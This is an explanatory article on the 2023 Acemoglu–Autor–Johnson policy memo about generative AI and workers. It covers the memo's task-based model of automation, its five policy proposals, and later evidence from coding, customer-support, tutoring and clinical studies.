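# "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?": the 2023 policy memo by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson

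## The memo, its authors and its argument in outline

*Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) is a policy memo by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is about how generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, will affect jobs and pay. The three argue that generative AI could make the skills of ordinary workers more valuable, but that companies are mostly using it to replace and monitor workers. They also argue that the US federal government could change this with five policies. The subtitle, "Choosing a path of machines in service of minds", reflects their view that the direction of the technology is a choice.

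The memo is thirteen pages long, including two of references and notes. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson collected no new data and estimated no model for it. All the evidence comes from earlier research, much of it their own. Of the 22 works in the reference list, 12 have at least one of the three as an author. Relying on earlier research is normal for a policy memo, but it means the argument can be no stronger than that research.

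### Publication

The memo was published by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, a research group that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson direct together. The current version is dated 19 September 2023 and marked "Revised". In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Johnson called the memo the initiative's "inaugural policy memo". It came out four months before the initiative officially launched on 22 January 2024.

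In October 2023 the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, reissued the memo as Policy Insight 123. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson announced that version in a column on VoxEU, CEPR's site for short pieces by economists, and adapted the advice for European readers. They also changed the date when the healthy balance between automation and new kinds of work broke down, from some time after 1970 in the memo to around 1980 in the column. They gave no reason, and they kept the phrase "the ensuing five decades", which fits only the earlier date. The later date fits better with the view that computers caused the change, since hardly any office had a personal computer in 1970.

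The authors wanted legislators to read the memo. Acemoglu (2023) cited it in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, written for a US Senate forum on 2 November. MIT then included it in a set of AI policy briefs for US policymakers, which the MIT AI Hardware Program (2023) dates to 11 December. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2024) later posted a Chinese translation.

### The authors and their funding

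Acemoglu contributed the account of automation, which he developed over several years with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separated two forces in the labour market: machines take work away from people, and new work appears that needs people. The memo's history of the twentieth century presents that idea in plain language.

Autor has spent two decades studying which parts of a job computers can do and, more recently, where new kinds of work come from. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database covering eight decades of new job titles; the memo draws on their 2022 working paper. They found that most Americans now work in specialties first recorded after 1940, which is evidence against the fear that machines will use up the supply of jobs.

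Acemoglu and Johnson published their book *Power and Progress* in 2023, four months before the memo. In it they go through a thousand years of technology and ask who got the gains. They open with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 1791 design for a prison in which unseen guards could watch everyone. The idea came from his brother Samuel, who had wanted it for a factory. That history makes the memo's concern with workplace surveillance easier to understand.

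The book's list of remedies is longer than the memo's. MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) mentions a tax on digital advertising, data ownership rights for internet users, and the repeal of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. None of these is among the memo's five policies. The memo is about work and does not cover the concerns about democracy and social media raised in the book.

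Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson (MIT Better World, 2025). The committee honoured their research on political and economic institutions, not the memo.

According to a note on the last page, a gift from the Hewlett Foundation established the initiative, and the NOMIS Foundation supported the research. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, lists a $7.5 million, five-year grant, awarded in November 2021, for a new centre on economy and society. The Hewlett Foundation (2022) said it wanted universities to help "rethink and replace neoliberalism", meaning the free-market approach to policy of the previous forty years.

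The same note refers readers to a longer list of disclosures on the book's web page. There, Acemoglu reports support for related projects from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, among others; Autor also lists Google, and Johnson lists only MIT's business school. So the authors have taken money from the Hewlett Foundation, which wants less faith in markets, and from some of the companies whose choices they criticise. Both facts are relevant, but neither is decisive, since a good part of the research behind the memo is older than the Hewlett grant.

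### The terms

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which an employer can assign to a person or a machine. A waiter, for example, takes orders, carries plates, handles payment and calms unhappy customers. A tablet on the table can take orders and payment but can't do the rest, so the restaurant still has waiters, though perhaps fewer of them and with a different mix of tasks.

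Automation is the use of machines or algorithms for tasks that people previously performed. One of the memo's examples is the telephone switchboard, where equipment now connects the calls that operators once connected by hand. The operators lost those tasks and, as a result, employers' demand for their labour, a loss called displacement.

New task creation has the opposite effect, producing work that did not exist before and that needs people. In a profile of Acemoglu for an MIT magazine, Michael Blanding gives the example of railways, which put some older forms of transport out of business but also needed engine drivers, conductors, ticket sellers and maintenance crews.

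The labour share is the part of national income, or of an industry's value added, that goes to workers. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $60 of that goes to the staff, its labour share is 60%. The labour share for American businesses outside farming was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, which Quartz (2026) reported as the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share index (*Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026) fell by a further 1.9% between the first quarter and the third. The cause can't be determined from these figures alone, but they are a reason economists care who gains from a new technology as well as how much it produces.

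Generative AI is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind, such as a letter drafted by ChatGPT. Earlier computers followed explicit rules, so programmers could automate only tasks whose steps they could write down. Nobody can write down the steps for producing a good letter, but generative AI can still produce one. It might therefore replace the person who used to write the letter, or help someone who could never write a good one alone.

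### The argument

Acemoglu and colleagues begin by arguing that digital technology has widened income inequality over the past forty years, which they present as the consensus among economists. Personal computers made educated people more productive. Other tools took over tasks in factories and offices, mostly from people without a four-year college degree. For much of the twentieth century, new tasks had made up for such losses. Then good new work for people without degrees began to appear more slowly, and more of them ended up in cleaning, security and food service.

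Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson then claim that AI need not continue this pattern, because its effect depends on how people develop and apply it. Autor told MIT News, "The direction of technology is something we choose". The rest of the memo depends on this claim, but they spend little time defending it. They concede that some automation by AI is inevitable. Their main support is that automation and new work once grew together, which is good evidence that outcomes can differ but weaker evidence that anyone steered them.

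Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that companies are mostly choosing automation and surveillance, for several reasons. A manager can easily defend a machine that appears to cut costs, while training people looks messy and uncertain. Machines also don't complain about pay or join unions. And the AI field is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, which encourages researchers to imitate workers rather than equip them.

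These are plausible motives, but the memo gives no count of AI products, budgets or projects to show how common each choice was in 2023. The claim about surveillance has even less support. It appears in the summary, the introduction and the recommendations, but without a citation. Acemoglu gave the senators somewhat more evidence, writing that in the late 2010s the workplaces quickest to adopt AI were those with tasks it could automate, and that they cut back their hiring at the same time. This evidence predates generative AI.

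The authors also respond to two optimistic objections. One is that automation will make the economy so productive that everybody gains. They accept that this can happen, but expect the gains to be very uneven and to go mostly to the owners of capital. The other is that AI will reduce inequality by automating the work of well-paid professionals. They expect those professionals to compete for lower-paid jobs and push down wages in those jobs.

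Their alternative is human-complementary AI, which helps people do their work better or do work they could not do before. For example, an AI tool could give an electrician the information she needs to diagnose a rare fault, or help a highly trained immigrant with her limited English so that she can use her training. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson see the most promise in education, health care and the skilled trades, and they take three early studies of AI tools, all by other researchers, as proof that the idea can work.

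Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think companies won't take this path on their own, because an employer's interests differ from a country's. "A country is not a business," they write. A firm that replaces a worker saves the wages but doesn't account for the lost tax revenue or the damage to the town. Public employers face similar pressure. A school district short of money may find software that saves on teachers more attractive than software that improves teaching.

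That is the case for government action, and the authors recommend five federal policies:

1. Equalise the tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms.
2. Update workplace safety rules to limit the surveillance of workers, and look for ways to give workers a say in how AI develops.
3. Spend more public money on research into human-complementary technology.
4. Create a centre of AI expertise within the government to help regulators and other officials.
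5. Use that expertise to advise whether supposedly human-complementary products are good enough for publicly funded schools and health care.

Someone can accept all of the history and still reject this list, for two opposite reasons. If companies find that equipping workers is more profitable than replacing them, they will do it without government help. If AI becomes good enough to do both the electrician's diagnosis and the repair, no tax rate or research grant will keep her expertise valuable for long. The case for the list therefore depends on AI that equips workers being technically possible but neglected by companies. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are modest about the odds of success and call the whole project "a tall order".

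### The missing definition

The phrase "pro-worker" appears only in the memo's title. Throughout the text, the authors write instead about "human-complementary" technology, which they also never formally define. They come closest when they write that new technologies can complement workers by letting them work more efficiently, do higher-quality work, or accomplish tasks that were previously infeasible.

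A tool can make workers more efficient without making them better off. If a program halves the time a clerk needs for each invoice, whether the clerk is better off depends on whether the firm now wants twice as many invoices processed or half as many clerks. The memo has no test for telling these cases apart. Products also can't be sorted into automating and complementary ones by what they do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson observe that the tools in the three studies they cite "automate and augment human work simultaneously". This matters in practice because two of the five policies require an official to decide which technologies count as human-complementary.

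The label spread anyway. In the VoxEU column the authors urged readers to use AI "in a pro-worker fashion", and Acemoglu told the Senate forum about "human-complementary, pro-worker tools", using the two adjectives as if they meant the same thing. In November 2025 the initiative relaunched as part of a larger MIT centre on inequality, and a photograph in MIT News' *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches* shows him speaking there in a baseball cap with "pro-worker AI" on it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) defined the term in February 2026 in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, reserving it for technologies that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

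## How automation is said to lower wages and widen inequality

The memo's account of automation is based on a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo developed in 2018 and 2019. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which of the memo's claims follow from it and which are too strong.

### The arithmetic of tasks

In the model, an economy produces goods and services by completing a fixed number of tasks, and either people or machines do each one. In the simplest version, every task earns an equal slice of income. The labour share is then just the fraction of tasks that people do, and the average wage follows from it:

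wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 a year and people do seven of ten tasks. The average wage is $70,000, and the owners of the machines get the other $30,000. If a machine takes over one of the seven tasks, labour's share of output drops from 70% to 60%. The new average wage depends on how much more the economy produces as a result.

| Rise in output per worker | Labour share | Average wage | Machine owners' income per worker |
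|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 5% | 60% | $63,000 | $42,000 |
| 16.7% | 60% | $70,000 | $46,667 |
| 30% | 60% | $78,000 | $52,000 |

Workers gain only if output per worker rises by more than 16.7%. Mediocre automation therefore hurts them most. The memo gives the example of an airline that sends callers through unhelpful menus. The airline saves on staff, but hardly anyone gets better service. The workers lose the task, and almost no extra output makes up for it. A much better machine would lower prices, leaving customers with money to spend on other things that people make.

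New tasks have the opposite effect. The model still has ten tasks, because each new one replaces an old one. If a new task for people replaces one that a machine was doing, people again do seven of the ten. With the 5% rise in output, the average wage would then be $73,500, more than workers earned at the start.

This version assumes that all workers are alike and employed, so harm can appear only as lower pay, not as unemployment. It also can't show which workers lose. In their 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues describe a robot that installs electrical cable. Cheaper installation might lead builders to order far more cabling, but they would not need installers for it. The installers' knowledge of cabling would be worth little in whatever work they did next.

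### The downward cascade

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect professionals who lose their jobs to AI to pull down pay in the jobs they turn to. In a hypothetical case, many accountants earning $90,000 lose their jobs, can't find other accounting work and apply for $60,000 jobs running payroll at small companies. The companies can now fill those jobs for $55,000, and some of the people who would once have got them look for work in shops, where the extra applicants hold down pay. The memo calls this a "downward cascade". Its main evidence is Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 study of US wage inequality. According to the memo, such research shows that workers displaced by digital technology had slower pay growth and then began to compete with lower-paid groups, whose pay fell as a result.

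Ride-hailing gives some idea of how newcomers can lower pay, although those drivers came because the job had become easier to enter. A phone with a map made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. In the text they say the number of drivers grew by around 60%, but the counts they give in a note, 288,971 and 780,371, imply growth of 170%, so one of the two must be wrong. They also point out that many of the new drivers would otherwise have had worse-paid work, so the fall in average earnings does not mean that every driver lost.

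The cascade is a good reason to think that shop workers won't gain when accountants lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that inequality between the two groups will grow. If accountants lose $30,000 and shop workers lose $1,000, both are worse off but the gap between them is smaller. The cascade's reach down the pay scale also depends on which jobs displaced workers can do. An accountant could start in a shop next week but would need years of training to become an electrician.

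### Is displacement "never good"?

In the memo's summary, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that "simply displacing workers" is never good for the labour market. In the main text they drop "simply" and claim that displacement "will never be good for workers or for the labor market". But they also concede that workers can gain from very productive automation.

The two claims can't both be true as written. In the last row of the table, a machine displaces people and the average wage rises by 11%. The claim can hold if "simply" means displacement with little or no gain in productivity, but then it is much weaker and is no longer a reply to people who expect AI to be very productive.

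Acemoglu and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 paper, where they write that automation may raise wages even while it displaces workers and lowers the labour share. They add that it is not "intrinsically undesirable", and give the example of diabetics, who can now cheaply measure their own blood glucose, a test that once required an expert. They still hold that automation always lowers the labour share in the industry where it happens, and that the people whose expertise it replaces bear most of the losses. They also care about the labour share itself, because a few people own most of the capital. When income moves from wages to capital, the gap between the richest households and everyone else widens, even if wages are rising.

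This argument is better than the one in the memo, but less alarming. A worker whose pay has risen 11% may not mind much that machine owners' income has risen 73%. Whether she should mind is partly a political question, and Acemoglu and colleagues treat it as one. They worry about how concentrated wealth affects democracy.

### What earlier automation did

British textile workers experienced both effects in the model. The new spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution made yarn so cheap that the country needed more weavers to use it. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and according to Acemoglu and colleagues, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Wages eventually recovered as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created new jobs, but too late to help most of the weavers.

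Acemoglu and colleagues take their recent US figures from a 2026 book by Acemoglu. Workers' share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, while labour's share of national income fell from 58% to 52%. (The national figure is a different measure from the 53.7% for businesses outside farming in 2026.) By the wage equation, value added per worker in manufacturing had to rise by 61% over those 35 years, or about 1.4% a year, just to keep average pay where it was. Manufacturing pay could still have grown, but much more slowly than value added per worker.

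Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write only that automation "is associated with" the declines, and they also blame import competition for the loss of factory jobs. Automation and import competition happened in the same decades and often in the same industries, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing regions doesn't settle how much automation contributed either. Labour's share of national output in 2020 was 60.5% in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa, so more automation doesn't have to mean a lower share. But the two regions differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that new tasks made the difference.

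Autor and colleagues have better evidence, because they measured new work and automation separately. To measure new work, they compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles, each of which lists about 35,000. This showed them when a specialty first became common enough to list. Airplane designer was added in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and wind turbine technician in 2010. They estimate that in 2018 roughly 60% of American workers were in specialties newer than 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

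These percentages are rough. The bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, the researchers assumed that 40% of its workers did new work. When they checked this method against detailed records for 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one. The true figure may therefore be below 60%. Some "new" work is also old work that has become more common. For example, restaurants had sommeliers long before the title entered the index in 2010.

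The change after 1980 matters more for the memo. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including factory and clerical jobs. After 1980, far less of it appeared in middle-paid occupations. New professional jobs made up for all of that decline among people with college degrees, but for people without degrees the replacement was mostly low-paid work in personal and health services. The study therefore supports the memo's claim that new work stopped helping workers without college degrees as it once had. It is better evidence that new work moved to different occupations than for the broader claim that task creation slowed down overall.

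Autor and colleagues used software to compare the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning that it might increase demand for an occupation's skills, if it resembled what the occupation produces. A 1999 patent for a method of repairing fingernails matched the work of nail technicians in this way. A patent could count as both or neither.

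The researchers found that new job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, and that automation did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations with more augmentation and shrank in those with more automation. Because growing occupations may also attract inventors, they repeated the test using only inventions they could trace to breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the result held.

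This strongly supports treating the two kinds of technology as different forces, but the evidence that the balance between them has worsened is weaker. Autor and colleagues found signs that automation reduced demand for workers more after 1980 than before, while augmentation increased it no more than it had before. They warn, however, that their measures are too imprecise for definitive conclusions. They also found that competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new work in the occupations it hit, so a shortage of new tasks is not purely a result of the technology companies chose.

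### Why companies might choose badly

None of this would call for government action if companies automated only when doing so benefited the economy. The memo's reasons for doubting this were mostly the attitudes of managers who would rather deal with machines than people and of researchers who want to build AGI. These attitudes may be real, but a company that gives up profits because its managers dislike unions should in time lose business to one that doesn't.

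In 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues added another reason, one that competition won't necessarily remove. Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, often because a profitable company depends on what they know. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Say a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn only $30 in another job, and a machine can do her work for $35 an hour. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her, and she loses $10 an hour by moving to the other job. If the $30 reflects what her work there is worth, the economy is spending $35 on a machine to free up labour worth $30, so total output falls even though profits rise.

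Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo as evidence that companies do this. As they describe it, companies aim automation at the tasks with high rents, and workers' earnings suffer. This is the most convincing part of the market-failure argument, since it doesn't require managers to be mistaken or prejudiced. Surveillance can have a similar effect. A manager who can watch every keystroke has less need to pay well to keep people motivated, so the company can keep more of the profit even if it replaces nobody.

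The other main addition is path dependence, meaning that past choices make some later ones easier. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software. Start-ups often hope to sell their products to those companies or be bought by them, so they build what suits them. A tool that takes years to develop and requires retraining users struggles to compete with one that is ready now. The tax code, which the authors believe favours equipment over hiring, also encourages automation.

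Acemoglu and colleagues admit to several gaps in this case. If companies are neglecting profitable tools only because developers haven't built them yet, the market should eventually catch up. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn something new. The authors have no good measure of how much AI investment goes into automation, rely on anecdotes, and call their view an "informal assessment". A critic can reasonably answer that companies aren't building more pro-worker AI because it doesn't work well enough or customers don't want it. The authors doubt that this is the whole story, which is a fair judgement, but they haven't shown it to be true.

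Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have little to report on what generative AI has already done to jobs. Their clearest case is translation, where US employment has declined modestly and forecasters expect it to fall further. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 52% of American workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Of those who used AI at work, 42% thought it would reduce their opportunities, against 30% of those who didn't. The users' greater pessimism is interesting because they have seen what the tools can do. But the survey measured worry rather than job losses, and the decline of one occupation can't show what is happening to employment as a whole.

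### If machines can do the new tasks too

In the model, new tasks help workers only if people get them. In the nineteenth century it was safe to assume they would, because machines that took over old tasks, such as looms, could not do new ones, such as driving a train. If AI can learn a new task as soon as it appears, a machine will do it, and people will still have six tasks out of ten.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who built the model with Acemoglu, examines where automation could eventually lead. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production is a likely example. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is "supplementary", meaning that people value it but growth doesn't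 depend on it.

Restrepo shows why comparative advantage, economists' usual reply, would not protect bottleneck work. The reply is that even if machines are better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at. But the number of people is fixed in Restrepo's model while computing power grows. If only people did one essential task, it would hold back everything else until it became worthwhile to use computers for it as well. Computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them or have some of the supplementary work to themselves.

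Workers' wages stay above zero because employing a worker saves computing power, which always has other uses. But nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. If replicating an hour of an accountant's work takes $50 of computing, she can earn at most $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. In the model, the average wage is higher than before AGI, but output keeps growing with computing power while wages don't, so the labour share shrinks towards zero.

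Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace. The paper presents this only as an "intriguing possibility". The prospect is not very comforting, because people would keep this work by doing it for less than the computing would cost.

The model gives no date for any of this. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all of today's computers together perform 10²¹. The world's roughly eight billion brains therefore have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all those computers. The labour share gets close to zero only when computers have many times the capacity of all human brains, or when AI can do human work with far less computing than a brain uses.

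Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is "distant", though they can't rule it out, and that it would be foolish to plan for only one future. They also argue that AI is better suited to helping workers than to replacing them, because a machine working alone has to be right nearly every time, while a doctor can get plenty of use from a tool that is sometimes wrong.

The point about planning is sound. If there is a fair chance that human expertise will still matter in twenty years, it makes sense to invest in it. The point about reliability depends on how reliable current AI is, and AI has improved quickly since they made that point in February 2026. AI that falls short of full AGI could also weaken their argument. If it stayed bad at plumbing but quickly learned the new office tasks that would otherwise have gone to people, the labour share would keep falling long before machines could do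 everything.

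## How AI could make workers' expertise more valuable

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that machines have already taken over so many routine tasks that a large share of today's jobs consists of solving problems and making decisions. Workers often have more information than they have time to read, or lack a piece of knowledge they need. They argue that generative AI can help with both problems by finding the relevant information and presenting it when the worker has to decide.

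"Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" uses the example of an electrician to show how this could work. If she meets a fault she has never seen, she might have to pass the job to a specialist. With an AI tool, she can describe the symptoms, get a list of likely causes, test them and make the repair herself. She may not need the tool the next time she sees that fault. If there are enough jobs like this, her skills become worth more.

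To make a worker's expertise more valuable, an AI tool has to give suggestions that are good enough to be worth her time but still take expertise to follow. If they are so clear that anyone could follow them, her employer can send someone cheaper to do the job.

In 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues described a real tool of this kind, built by Schneider Electric. Workers send it photographs of faulty equipment, and it suggests steps based on problems that experienced electricians have documented. Engineers reportedly finish their maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no wage data and acknowledge that it could increase competition among these workers.

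Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give a better example from China, where food couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building. Couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that turned these couriers' typed messages into speech and the customers' replies into text. The couriers' reviews caught up, and their performance then overtook that of other couriers. They already knew the job and lacked only a way to talk with customers by phone, which AI could provide.

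The memo also predicts new work in occupations that AI partly automates, such as accounting and programming. People would oversee the software, talk to customers and offer more sophisticated services.

### Education, health care and the skilled trades

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson apply this idea to three fields. In education, a teacher has to choose one pace for a whole class because individual teaching costs too much. An AI tutor could take each pupil through a problem step by step, leaving the teacher more time for instruction and richer lessons. They think schools would then need additional teachers who understand AI, but they also worry that schools will use AI to employ fewer teachers.

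Nurse practitioners already diagnose and prescribe, work that only doctors once did. With AI's help, other nurses and technicians might also diagnose routine problems and recommend treatment.

The third field is what the memo calls modern craft work, such as plumbing and electrical repair. These workers are in short supply, and AI could train them and guide them through unfamiliar jobs. The memo considers them safe from replacement for now because robots lack their dexterity and judgment. But dexterity protects their jobs better than their pay, because if AI supplies all the judgment, they will be competing with people who have only basic manual skills.

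### The three experiments

The memo's evidence that AI can supplement expertise comes from three early studies. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server. They randomly chose 45 of them to receive GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others.

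The memo describes this 55.8% reduction in time as "about 56% faster", which understates the effect, since the Copilot group worked at more than twice the speed of the control group. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The researchers also paid participants more for finishing sooner, and assessed the code only by checking that it passed twelve tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind Copilot.

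Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second task. This group took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the rest, and independent graders scored their work 18% higher. The weakest writers improved most. The correlation between people's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so their own ability mattered much less when they could use it.

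According to the memo, such tools augment workers because people still apply their expertise to turn the AI's draft into a finished product. Noy and Zhang found little sign of this. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted the tool's first answer unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but on average they were active for 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text. Those who edited longer did not get better grades, and the ChatGPT users scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output.

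That may be partly because the tasks required no knowledge of a particular company or customer. Noy and Zhang expect people to contribute more in real jobs, where such knowledge matters.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a real job. A software company gradually gave its customer-support agents a tool that suggested replies during online chats. The memo relied on the 2023 draft, which covered 5,179 agents and found that the tool helped them solve 14% more problems per hour. The journal version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covered 5,172 agents and found a 15% gain. The estimated gain for novices was 34% in the draft, while a 2024 revision put it at 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents.

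The memo also reports that novices using AI took three months to reach a level that had previously taken ten. In the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that agents with two months' experience and AI do as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Two of the findings support the electrician example. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, because agents already knew how to solve the common ones and it had too few past cases of the rarest ones to suggest anything. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it were still more productive than they had been before using it, so they had apparently learned from it.

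Results in one call centre may not hold in another. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not resolve more of the underlying problems. It also disrupted the work of the best agents.

None of the three studies in the memo measured wages or employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, the firm's demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. Noy and Zhang explain why measures of speed and quality can't show how AI will affect wages. If only an expert programmer can check AI's code, programmers' wages could rise. But if basic knowledge is enough, far more people could do the job, and wages could fall even as productivity rises.

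### What happened in programming

Programming now has the most evidence. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 802 developers there. Output per developer approached double only after ten months. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice.

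The gain was similar for junior and senior developers. This differs from the results of the memo's studies and of an earlier experiment with a coding assistant at three companies. In that experiment, less experienced developers gained most, according to MIT Sloan. AI may therefore help experts more as it improves, though evidence from one company can't establish that. The company paid for unlimited AI use, and its developers chose when to start using it.

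The extra code created more work for the people who check it, as the memo would predict, and each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. But within months AI reviewed more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to withdraw did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Developers who adopted the full range of AI tools saved 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewing, testing and other work that still depends on people.

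They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model, with equal weight on code and human effort, shows how much that matters:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, tripling the amount of code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

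This should be good for the people at the bottleneck, because their effort limits output. But companies may respond by changing the work. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that an obvious first step is to make teams smaller, and that better AI should ease the bottlenecks. Customers also may not want much more software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

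### Tutors and clinicians

Evidence from tutoring is more encouraging for the memo's argument. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a trial of an AI tool that advises human tutors during lessons. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic, and the gain reached 9 points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. The tutors also used better teaching methods. However, the effect on learning may be small. The researchers roughly estimate that a year with the tool might raise scores on a standard test by 0.024 standard deviations.

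*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who got help in maths from an AI model later solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Several tutors said they had learned new teaching methods from the model. A head teacher could take these results as a reason to give tutors AI or to hire fewer tutors.

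Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to support its clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the first version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda concluded that the tool needed to step in at important decisions, but without so many alerts that clinicians would ignore them. It is therefore difficult to design a tool that helps "at the right time," as the memo puts it.

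AI that diagnosed better than the clinician using it would be a harder problem for the memo, because people don't automatically improve on what AI can do alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If that holds for diagnosis, AI will make a nurse's other skills more useful without making her diagnostic judgment much more valuable.

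### Five kinds of technology

In their 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies more carefully than they did in the memo. They begin with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024.

The Automator uses cameras and sensors to direct a worker's every move, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The Assistant helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners do work that airlines once gave to senior mechanics. The third tool, Liftoff, teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, which is a growing field where they would compete with almost no existing technicians.

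Workers earn a high wage for their expertise only if employers need it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both direct traffic, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply this rule to five kinds of technology. Among these, labour-augmenting technology makes workers better at tasks they already do, and capital-augmenting technology does the same for machines. Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do tasks that once required more expertise.

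| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replacing a manual one | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Oximeter that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Ambiguous |
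| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

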